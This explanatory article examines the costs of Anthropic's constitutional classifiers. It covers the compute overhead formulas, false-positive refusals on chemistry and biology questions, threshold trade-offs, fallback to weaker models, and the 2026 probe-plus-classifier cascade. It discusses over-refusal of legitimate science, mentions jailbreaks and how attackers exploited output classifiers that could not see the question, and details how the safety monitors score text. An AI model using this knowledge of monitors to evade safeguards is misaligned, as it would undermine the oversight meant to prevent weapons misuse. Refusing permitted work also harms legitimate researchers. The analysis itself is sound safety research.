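# What Anthropic's misuse safeguards cost: compute, refusals and blocked science questions

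## What the safeguards do and how their cost is counted

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard called ASL-3, it has run automatic filters on its strongest models to keep them from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. At first the filters covered only biological weapons. The filters use computing power and block some harmless questions, especially in biology and chemistry. Anthropic has published figures for both effects, but they measure different things in different units, so comparing them directly can easily mislead.

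### Why Anthropic filters its models

Anthropic's safeguards concern people with some scientific training and no experience with weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science or engineering background to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. The experts Anthropic consulted described this work as slow and prone to failure, so a novice would need help many times. The filters are therefore meant to block long chains of instruction. They are not meant to block facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, but they often do.

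*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the filters, says a model would make a real difference to a novice only if its answers were specific, covered nearly all the questions that came up along the way, and were reliable, because a novice cannot check them.

Claude's ordinary training already teaches it to refuse such requests. Attackers bypass that training with prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article that accompanied the paper, gives very long prompts and unusual capitalisation as examples. A universal jailbreak works on the vast majority of questions in a field, so a single one effectively gives a novice a model without safeguards. Anthropic built the filters mainly to make universal jailbreaks hard to find.

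### One request, from question to answer

Each filter is a constitutional classifier, a language model that Anthropic has retrained solely to judge whether a text breaks a written set of rules. The rules, called a constitution, list permitted topics, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden ones, such as recipes for mustard gas. A version of Claude that has not been trained to avoid harm writes sample questions and answers on both kinds of topic. The researchers then have these samples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifier on the results and a pool of harmless exchanges. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted topics essential for limiting needless refusals.

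Suppose an environmental chemist asks Claude how to extract and purify traces of an organophosphate pesticide from soil. Organophosphates are chemically related to nerve agents, so the question is close to a subject the safeguards block. The original system, from early 2025, would have handled it as follows.

The input classifier processes everything that goes into the model: the question, the earlier turns of the conversation and any standing instructions from the software developer. A fixed template surrounds this text and includes the question of whether any of it seeks or gives information useful for causing mass harm with chemicals, or tries to set up a cipher. The classifier predicts the next word of the verdict, and its confidence in "harmful" is the score. If the score passes a set threshold, the system blocks the request and the chemist gets no answer.

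If the score stays below the threshold, the guarded model (the Claude model that the filters protect) writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chemist sees them appear one after another.

At each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful. It sees only the reply, not the question, so the input classifier has to catch attempts to agree on a code. A passage on washing soil with a solvent would presumably score low. If the reply drifted towards purifying a compound on the list of chemical weapons, the score would rise, and the system would stop the reply in mid-sentence at the first token above the threshold. It cannot withdraw what the chemist has already read. Checking at every token lets the text stream, since a classifier that judged only finished replies would make every user wait for the end.

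### Refusals by the model and refusals by the classifier

A refusal can therefore come from either of two sources. The guarded model may decline in its own words because it was trained to, or a classifier may interrupt it regardless of what it was about to write. Anthropic includes trained refusals in its baseline standard, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and adds the real-time classifiers under ASL-3.

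Software can tell a classifier refusal from a trained one by its label. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier refusal arrives with the label "refusal" and often a category such as "bio". A trained refusal is ordinary text, so a person or another model has to read it to recognize it as a refusal.

The distinction matters because only the refusals that the classifiers add should count against them. If the model would have refused a question anyway, a classifier block makes no difference to the user. In one of their tests on chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues first recorded which questions the guarded model refused on its own, then counted classifier blocks only among the rest.

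### The costs and who bears them

Inference overhead is the extra computing cost of running the classifiers, as a percentage of the cost of running the guarded model alone. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from Anthropic's price list, which gives one price for each token a model reads and a higher one for each token it writes. Take an input of *N* tokens and a reply of *M* tokens. The guarded model reads *N* and writes *M*. The input classifier reads *N* and writes one token, its verdict, while the output classifier reads *M* and writes nothing. If *A* and *B* are the guarded model's prices for reading and writing, and *a* and *b* are the classifiers' prices, then

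$$\text{inference overhead} = \frac{(N+M)\,a + b}{N A + M B}$$

Under this formula, building a classifier on a small, cheap model greatly reduces the overhead, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage when it guards a more expensive model. The estimate uses prices in place of the real cost of the machines and assumes that the output classifier reads each finished reply once. It leaves out the slower, more powerful classifiers that Anthropic runs on past traffic to look for jailbreaks that got through. In its comparison of systems, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the cost of the earlier classifiers at 100 per cent, so its percentages are not inference overhead in the sense used here.

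Anthropic pays this cost initially, but it is less clear whether customers end up paying it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says the first classifiers made the company's models "more expensive to use", but doesn't say how much of that expense Anthropic passed on in its prices. Every paying customer, including those who never ask about biology, shares any expense that Anthropic passes on.

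Delay is the extra time a user waits for the first word or the whole reply. Sharma and colleagues say a filter must add little delay to be usable, but their cost estimate covers only computing. Because all traffic passes through the classifiers, any delay affects every user.

A refusal counts as a cost only when it is a false positive, meaning that a classifier fired on a legitimate request. Anthropic built the filters to stop real weapons work, so refusals that do so are not a cost. False positives fall on a small group of researchers, clinicians and students whose subjects lie close to the forbidden topics. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had knowingly frustrated legitimate biology users in this way.

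Fallback reduces the harm of a false positive by handing a flagged request to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing it, as happens with biology questions on Claude Fable 5. The user gets an answer, though possibly a worse one. Anthropic recommended an early, manual form of this in *Handling stop reasons*, where it advised developers who met frequent refusals on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 to try the older Sonnet 4. Without fallback, according to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, a developer's software had to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, or the refusals would continue.

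The automatic version has costs of its own:

- **Capability.** According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the weaker model stays on for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a paper that a virologist uploads can set off a fallback even if her question would not.
- **Time.** When a classifier declines before any output, the wait for the first word includes the failed attempt.
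- **Money.** Under the rules as of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a biology refusal even if it comes before a single word of the answer, and charges separately for the weaker model's reply. It gives as its reasons that the charge disrupts large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards and that false positives in this category are few. For the scientist behind one of those few, it means paying for an attempt that produced nothing.

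In the wider debate on AI safety, an alignment tax is whatever a developer or user gives up, in money, speed or capability, to make a system safer. All the costs above are alignment taxes, whether they fall on Anthropic or on a virologist. An alignment bonus is a gain in capability or usefulness that comes from safety work, as there would be if the research behind a filter also made Claude better at answering chemistry questions.

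### The units in which refusals are reported

A query is one message to the model. A conversation usually holds several queries, and a session, one stretch of use, can hold several conversations. An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. In one day, a group of users sends 1,000 queries in 200 conversations over 50 sessions. One user, a biologist, sends 20 queries in a single session, and the classifier fires on four of them, in two conversations. It fires on no other user's queries. Anthropic then retrains the classifier, and on an identical day it fires on only one of the biologist's queries.

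| Unit | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all queries | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Share of all conversations | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of all sessions | 2% | 2% |
| Share of the biologist's own queries | 20% | 5% |
| Change in the number of flags | | down 75% |

Every figure in the table is correct. The share of sessions does not change. The change in the number of flags sounds dramatic, but readers can't tell from it how common flags were to begin with. They also can't tell from any of the shares of overall traffic that one person had a fifth of her questions blocked.

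Anthropic's publications use several of these units. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations and reported how much the safeguards increased refusals beyond those the model made alone. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate, defined as the proportion of queries refused, and compare it directly with the earlier figure, even though that figure is an increase and was measured on conversations. A flag rate is also not a false-positive rate, because it includes harmful requests as well as harmless ones and can include requests that the model would have refused without the safeguards. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported the change in the number of fallbacks.

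Counting fallbacks can also understate how many answers the weaker model writes. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's servers can send its later turns straight to the weaker model for about an hour, without a new refusal. Suppose each of the biologist's two affected conversations has five queries and falls back on the second. The classifier fires twice, but the weaker model writes eight answers, so a count of fallbacks misses six of them.

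### What the threshold decides

A classifier produces a score, and people set the threshold at which the system acts. With a given classifier, lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. Raising it blocks fewer legitimate requests but increases false negatives, which are harmful requests the system misses.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, they allowed the false-positive rate to rise by at most half a percentage point. The limits were a rate of 5 per cent on single-turn WildChat queries and a rise of 5 points on OR-Bench, a test set for needless refusals. Cunningham and colleagues likewise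 tuned several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat. A low refusal rate is therefore partly a design choice, and it is weak evidence of a classifier's quality unless it is reported with the share of attacks caught at the same setting.

Even a strict ceiling on the false-positive rate can leave many false positives for each dangerous request caught, because so few people want to build weapons. If ten requests in a million were dangerous, a classifier that flagged one legitimate request in a thousand would flag about 1,000 legitimate requests and at most ten dangerous ones. A long technical answer also gives the output classifier more chances to fire than a short one, because one token above the threshold is enough to stop everything that follows.

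Retraining can reduce both missed harmful requests and false positives, because a better classifier separates the scores of harmful and harmless requests more widely. Where the scores remain close, Anthropic deliberately keeps a safety margin by blocking some requests that are very likely harmless. It argues that one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false positive gives a user a worse answer.

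No threshold can separate some legitimate requests from harmful ones, because much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning harm could ask the same questions as these researchers in the same words, and a classifier that uses only the text would give both people the same score. Anthropic therefore lets life-science organisations apply for verification and then work under looser safeguards.

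## Offline tests: the first classifiers of 2025

The earliest figures on compute and refusals come from offline tests, in which researchers run a classifier on stored conversations or exam questions, away from the live service. Sharma and colleagues published them in January 2025, about four months before Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections. Two well-known figures from the paper, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on ordinary traffic and an inference overhead of 23.7 per cent, apply to a filter for chemical weapons alone. The same paper gives much higher refusal figures for two filters with rules on CBRN weapons in general.

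### From 44 per cent to 0.38 points

Sharma and colleagues built their prototype for a bug-bounty programme, in which outsiders tried to break the filter for prize money. They made its input and output classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the classifiers guarded, and trained them on rules about CBRN weapons. They prioritised resistance to attack in both the design and the thresholds. The prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Hardly any of that traffic can have concerned weapons, so nearly all the refusals must have been mistakes. The researchers called the prototype's refusal rates impractically high. They had wanted to find out whether a filter could withstand skilled attackers at all, so the 44 per cent figure does not indicate how much a commercial filter would refuse.

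Sharma and colleagues then kept the rules and rebuilt the classifiers by an improved method, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. On Claude.ai traffic the improved CBRN filter had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent, roughly one twenty-fifth of the prototype's refusal rate. The improved filter also let fewer attacks through on a sample of prompts from the bug-bounty programme, so weaker protection does not seem to explain the drop. But the attackers had written those prompts against the prototype and never got to probe the improved filter for weak points, so Sharma and colleagues warn that the comparison may not be fully representative.

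The researchers wrote narrower rules for their main measurements of refusals and compute. These rules cover only chemical weapons, not biological, radiological or nuclear ones. They forbid help with obtaining, making or weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list, and help with evading controls on the chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2. The filter based on these rules produced the 0.38-point increase in refusals and the 23.7 per cent increase in compute.

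| | Prototype | Improved CBRN filter | Chemical-weapons filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | CBRN weapons | The same CBRN rules | Chemical weapons only |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
| Result on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | About 1.74% false positives | Refusals up by 0.38 points |

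In return, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded in automated tests of the chemical-weapons filter fell from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. However, one participant in a public trial in February 2025 found a universal jailbreak.

The better figure for a filter with CBRN rules is the 1.74 per cent false-positive rate, not the 0.38-point increase in refusals, which comes from a later version with narrower rules. The first figure is more than four times the second, but the ratio is rough because the increase counts only refusals beyond those Claude made by itself. Anthropic's web article of February 2025 makes it easy to mistake 0.38 points for the figure for a full CBRN filter. It describes a prototype that covered CBRN weapons, then an "updated version" with a 0.38 per cent increase in refusals, without mentioning that the rules had narrowed or giving the 1.74 per cent figure.

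### Nineteen conversations in 5,000

Sharma and colleagues measured the rise in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations from users of the free service and of Pro, the paid plan for individuals. They compared how many conversations ended in a refusal with and without the chemical-weapons filter in front of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the October 2024 version. A rise of 0.38 percentage points in this sample is 19 conversations.

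The researchers largely determined the size of the rise when they set the thresholds. Their search for the best pair of thresholds allowed a rise of at most half a point on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and such a search tends to use up its allowance. The rise of a little under half a point on Claude.ai is therefore unsurprising.

Anthropic described the rise as "not statistically significant". In ordinary use the phrase means that a difference of this size could plausibly have arisen by chance even if the filter had no effect. The error bars on the paper's chart are 95 per cent confidence intervals from the standard formula for a proportion:

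$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of conversations refused and $n$ is 5,000. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude alone refused 50 of the conversations, or 1 per cent, and the filter brought the total to 69, or 1.38 per cent. The interval would run from 0.72 to 1.28 per cent without the filter and from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent with it, so the two bars would overlap. The interval for the difference would run from just below zero to 0.8 percentage points. Because that interval includes zero, the rise would narrowly fail the usual significance test. At the same rates, it would pass with a sample of about 6,300 conversations.

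This calculation treats the two bars as separate groups of conversations, but the researchers tested the filter on a single sample. A filter on top of a model can only add refusals. If the researchers also scored the same replies both times, the filter stopped 19 conversations that Claude would have continued, and chance affects only how typical the 5,000 conversations were. For 19 cases in 5,000, the same formula gives an interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.55 per cent. On a service with a million conversations a day, that would be between 2,100 and 5,500 extra refusals. "Not statistically significant" is therefore a poor reason to think the filter might add no refusals.

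The 19 may not all have been mistakes. The sample was ordinary traffic, and the researchers treated the whole rise as a rise in false positives. That is a fair approximation because so few people ask about nerve agents, but with only 19 cases, two or three real attempts would change the figure noticeably. In its 2026 article on the next generation of classifiers, Anthropic dropped the qualification and described the 0.38 per cent as an increase in refusals "on harmless queries".

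### Questions about chemistry

Because an average over all traffic mostly reflects people who never mention chemistry, Sharma and colleagues also ran the chemical-weapons filter on three sets of chemistry questions.

The everyday questions came from WildChat. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find conversations in which someone asked for chemical information, kept those it identified with at least 99 per cent confidence, and randomly sampled 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) refused 3.6 per cent of the 1,000 on its own, and the filter blocked another 3.4 per cent, nearly doubling the number of refusals from 36 to 70. That 3.4 per cent is about nine times the rise in refusals on general traffic. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 4.5 per cent, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

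Sharma and colleagues wrote that the extra false positives were more noticeable for chemistry but still relatively moderate. The researchers called these questions benign, but Claude had selected them by topic, not intent, and the topics included buying chemicals, so some of the 34 blocks may have been correct. However, the researchers had also used WildChat to set the thresholds, so the filter may have done better on this collection than it would on chemistry questions from elsewhere.

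Exam questions avoid the problem of judging intent, because they are written to test knowledge and any that the filter flags can be counted as false positives. The filter wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, and 26.05 per cent of those from GPQA, a graduate-level exam that specialists wrote to be hard even for people using a search engine. It did so even though its rules explicitly permit a long list of chemical topics.

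The filter wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the GPQA chemistry questions, which are difficult but legitimate. This is the largest false-positive rate in the paper for a filter the researchers considered practical, although it appears in an appendix and the abstract gives only the 0.38 figure. Working chemists don't spend the day on GPQA questions, so the 26 per cent is not an estimate of how often Claude would have turned them away.

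The researchers attribute the GPQA result to the classifier's limited ability. Telling a dangerous synthesis from a merely difficult one takes a good understanding of chemistry, which a small model may lack. As evidence, they report that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on both exams when robustness was held at 20 per cent. The finished filter, however, stopped about 95 per cent of attacks. A filter that has to catch only a fifth of attacks can let many borderline questions through, so it is unclear whether size helps as much at the stricter setting. A larger classifier also costs more to run, so using one to reduce mistaken refusals for chemists would raise Anthropic's computing bill.

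Chemistry probably doesn't account for all of the 19 conversations. If the filter blocked 3.4 per cent of chemistry conversations on Claude.ai and nothing else, chemistry would have to make up about a ninth of all traffic to produce a rise of 0.38 points, which seems high. Refusals may also come from the template around each input, which instructs the classifier to flag any text too garbled to understand and every conversation in which someone tries to teach Claude a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. Under these instructions, the classifier would be correct to block a hobbyist who wants to practise an invented language with Claude.

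### How the refusals came down

Sharma and colleagues say they reduced false positives after the prototype by adding rules on permitted content, recalibrating thresholds and using more augmentation (the rewriting of training samples described earlier).

The permitted list for the chemical-weapons filter has three kinds of entry. The first is harmless chemistry, such as the colours of fireworks or the manufacture of soap. The second is plainly harmful activity unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money or running a Ponzi scheme. The filter has to let these through because they are outside its purpose, and Claude's own training deals with them. The third is everyday topics, some of which share words with the forbidden rules, such as scaling up production in agriculture, purifying natural gas, or developing "release systems" for a computer program. A classifier trained on such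 words only in dangerous examples could learn to flag text for the words alone.

To test the permitted list, the researchers retrained the classifiers without the examples it had generated, while keeping a fixed pool of other harmless text. Including those examples improved robustness by over 40 per cent at the same limits on false positives. The researchers measured this gain in attacks caught, but a developer could raise the threshold to get fewer refusals instead. Removing any one of the three kinds of entry made the classifiers worse, and no single kind mattered most for both input and output. In early experiments, the researchers also looked for topics that a classifier wrongly blocked, added them to the list and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives further.

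The prototype's thresholds were set to prioritise robustness over everything else. Loosening them, which needs no new training, would have lowered its 44 per cent refusal rate somewhat but let more attacks through.

With more augmentation or more training data, the classifiers generally caught more attacks at a given false-positive rate. Augmentation probably helped because the researchers rewrote harmless examples as well as harmful ones, so a translation or an odd format was no longer a sign of danger in itself.

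According to the appendices, the researchers started the chemical-weapons classifiers from a version of Haiku that had been through general pretraining only. Versions already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because they had learned broader ideas of harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous. The researchers also left out training examples from their automated attack generator, because its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden topics that they blurred the boundary the classifier was meant to learn. The improved CBRN filter did use such examples, so it is even harder to say how much of the difference between 1.74 per cent and 0.38 points comes from the narrower rules.

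These experiments don't show how much each change contributed to the fall from 44 to 1.74 per cent. They vary one factor at a time in other classifiers, whereas the improved CBRN filter differed from the prototype in several ways at once, including the underlying model.

### Working out the 23.7 per cent

Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges to get values for the overhead formula given earlier. The average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average reply was 607. Inputs are so much longer presumably because a chat service resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, along with any documents the user has attached.

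Anthropic's price list gives $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $0.80 and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\frac{(19{,}323+607)\times 0.80+1\times 4}{19{,}323\times 3+607\times 15}=\frac{15{,}948}{67{,}074}\approx 23.8\%$$

which is within a tenth of a point of the published figure. In money, the average exchange costs 6.7 cents without the filter, and the filter adds 1.6 cents. About 97 per cent of the addition comes from the input classifier, because the inputs are so much longer than the replies.

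The prototype's classifiers were the same size as the model they guarded. At Sonnet's prices, the formula gives an overhead of about 89 per cent for the same traffic, so the switch to Haiku cut the estimated overhead by nearly three-quarters. The formula does not include the rules, so a Haiku filter with the full CBRN rules would have the same overhead as one for chemical weapons. To that extent, the savings in compute and the reduction in refusals were separate.

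Sharma and colleagues compared their filter with a simpler alternative, an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed to act as a classifier without retraining. By this arithmetic, that would also have added about 89 per cent to compute, or roughly 100 per cent if the model reasoned in writing before each verdict. Retraining let them use a much smaller model, and the retrained filter also increased refusals the least of all the options they tested.

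The estimate is based on prices, so it can change even when the amount of computation doesn't. On 5 December 2024, less than two months before the paper came out, Willison (2024) reported in the blog post *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%* that Anthropic had cut Haiku's price from $1 and $5 to $0.80 and $4. At the old price, the same filter on the same traffic would have had an overhead of 29.7 per cent. Prices also include a profit margin, and if Anthropic earns a different margin on Haiku than on Sonnet, the true share of computing power could be higher or lower than 23.7 per cent.

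The overhead also depends on the mix of traffic. The formula gives about 6 per cent for a 200-token question with a 1,000-token answer, because writing the answer takes most of the compute and the filter writes very little. It gives about 26 per cent for a 100,000-token document with a 500-token summary. If replies on Claude.ai grew to 5,000 tokens while inputs stayed the same, the average overhead would drop to under 15 per cent.

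Caching could change the figure further. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text that a model has recently processed and stored, but the published overhead matches a calculation at full price for every token. Suppose that nine-tenths of each input had been cached. If both the guarded model and the classifier could use the cache, the overhead would be about 17 per cent. If only the guarded model could, it would be about 79 per cent, because caching would lower the model's cost but not the classifier's. Sharma and colleagues assumed an efficient set-up, which makes the lower figure more relevant, but we can't tell from prices alone how efficient a real installation would be.

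The percentage overhead also depends on the price of the guarded model. Claude Opus 4 costs five times as much per token as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the chemical-weapons filter of 2025 would have added less than 5 per cent to the cost of running Opus 4. Anthropic's later overhead of about 1 per cent was for Opus 4, so part of the apparent fall from 23.7 per cent comes from that model's higher price.

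In 2025 Sharma and colleagues concluded that their filter kept the model practical to deploy. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, wrote that the extra compute and refusals had limited how far the filter could be deployed. The measurements had not changed, but the researchers could now compare them with those of a system that used less compute and refused fewer requests.

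### What stored conversations leave out

An offline test can't show how users would react to a filter. The 5,000 users had written to a Claude without these classifiers and had received its answers. When a real filter stops a reply, the user may rephrase the question, try three more times, switch to another company's model or give up. These reactions have different consequences, and the stored conversations don't record them or any delay the filter would cause.

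A random sample also contains very few of the people the filter affects most. If one conversation in 2,000 came from someone who works on toxic compounds, 5,000 conversations would include only two or three, too few to show how often the filter blocks such people. The chemistry exams partly make up for this, but their questions are self-contained. A chemist at work might paste in a protocol, ask why a yield was low and continue for twenty turns, any of which could set off either classifier.

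The traffic sample came from individual users of Claude.ai. It did not include companies and laboratories that reach Claude through their own software, or long automated tasks in which the model reads files and search results by itself. Pharmaceutical firms and university groups may well use Claude in those ways, and their refusal rate could be much higher or lower than the average Claude.ai user's.

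A sample from one period also cannot show how users' questions and the model's replies change over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average reply was about 600 tokens long. A stronger model attracts harder scientific questions and answers them more fully, and the GPQA result suggests that a small classifier makes mistakes most often on hard questions.

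## Shadow deployment: the cheaper second-generation classifiers

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described a second generation of constitutional classifiers. They had tested it for a month in a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers recorded what they would have blocked but let every reply through. The classifiers flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, and Anthropic estimates that they add roughly 1 per cent to compute. The first generation raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7 per cent. The saving in compute is well supported, and most of it has a clear technical cause. The fall in refusals is probably much smaller than these figures suggest, because the newer figure is the share of all queries flagged, while the older one is an increase in refusals.

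### One classifier for the whole exchange

The first generation's output classifier didn't receive the user's question, and attackers learned to exploit that. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. Like the old input classifier, it scores the prompt alone before Claude starts writing. As Claude writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. The system stores the classifier's work on the prompt to avoid repeating it for every batch.

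The researchers used their existing input classifier, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the exchange classifier without further training. They compared it with a rebuilt version of the older design, which paired a Haiku-based input classifier with an output classifier made from a smaller model. The exchange classifier took 50 per cent more compute to run than this pair, because a Haiku-sized model now had to process the replies as well, but attackers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often per attempt.

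Seeing the whole exchange may also help the classifier avoid refusing legitimate users. For example, a passage on extracting an organophosphate is less alarming when it answers a question about contaminated soil. On production traffic, the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073 per cent of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038 per cent, which is consistent with this explanation. But the two systems guarded different Claude models in the attack tests, and if they also did so on production traffic, their users may have asked different things.

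### A cheap first check

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running a Haiku-sized classifier on all of it wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages, called a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the user experiences a short delay at most. This let the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets.

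An earlier study by several of the same researchers gives a simple formula for the cost of a cascade. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, the cost on harmless traffic is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. In the 2026 cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, less than half the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77 per cent of that total, which is also the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

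The whole cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. More than half of that improvement came from the new second-stage classifier, which was built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran on more efficient software. It would have cut compute threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 from splitting the work between stages.

### Reading Claude's own activations

Since the first stage made up most of the remaining cost, the researchers looked for something cheaper to put in its place. They used a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes its input from computation the guarded model has already done. While Claude processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has worked out about the text so far. Claude needs them to choose the next word. The probe multiplies each activation by a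 learned weight and adds up the results:

$$p_t = \sigma\!\left(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\right)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the activations at token $t$ from all the layers, joined into one list. $W$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

Because Claude computes the activations anyway, the probe adds only the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They assume a guarded model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. One multiplication and one addition per activation come to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. Anthropic's models have different, undisclosed dimensions, but no plausible dimensions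 would make the two figures comparable.

The 2025 study gave the first evidence from Anthropic that a probe, which needs little compute, could also be accurate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several kinds of detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons, and compared them with ordinary classifiers built from smaller models. The best linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2 per cent as much compute as the guarded model. A version of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained matched a classifier that used 25 per cent as much. The researchers gave illustrative overheads of 0.1 and 4.25 per cent for these two methods, because the true values depend on confidential details of the models.

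Using a probe or a retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cut the computation needed more than tenfold, with no significant loss of accuracy. Probes are also faster because they can score a reply while the model is writing it. But the attacks used in the evaluation came from testers who were trying to beat other classifiers. Nobody had yet tried to fool the probes, and the researchers warn against trusting the accuracy figures until someone has.

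For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues changed the probe's training, partly to prevent needless refusals. They averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word would be less likely to cut off a reply. A running average has the same effect when the probe is in use.

They also had to deal with labels that apply only to whole exchanges. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to weapons and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent throughout the shared paragraph. To avoid this, the researchers gave the error at each token the weight

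$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged raw score and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A token with a raw score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, but it pays heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. On about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, the resulting probe did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5.

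### Combining the two scores

In the final system the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system calls in the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for this comparison using the same attacks they measured the result on, which slightly inflates it, but equal weights did nearly as well.

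The probe's score counts slightly more towards the decision than that of the classifier that checks it. Suppose a chemist's harmless question gets a raw score of 3 from the probe, equivalent to a 95 per cent probability of harm, and −3 from the classifier, equivalent to 5 per cent. The combined score is 0.3, or 57 per cent. If the system blocked everything above 50 per cent, it would block this question despite the classifier's low score. The real threshold isn't public, but the example shows that a second check does not remove all the probe's false alarms.

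### A month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic

The shadow deployment ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, so the combined score cleared about 99 per cent of the escalated exchanges.

A month of real traffic is better evidence than a sample of stored conversations. The first generation's 0.38-point rise rests on 19 conversations, whereas a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic must contain so many queries that sampling error hardly matters. The live test also used the questions people were asking at the time and the replies of a current model. It corrected at least one offline result. On stored attack exchanges, the researchers had found a setting at which the new system beat the Haiku 4.5 classifier with a hundredth of the compute. With 5.5 per cent of live traffic escalated, the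 compute saving over running that classifier on everything can't be more than about 18-fold.

Like an offline test, a shadow deployment doesn't measure how users respond to a block. It can also count the same dispute several times. A live filter might have ended a conversation at the first flag, but here the conversation continued, and each later query could set off the classifier again. The traffic may also have been unusual. Sonnet 4.5 already had live classifiers, so some of the biologists and chemists most likely to trigger the new system may have followed Anthropic's advice to switch to the older Sonnet 4.

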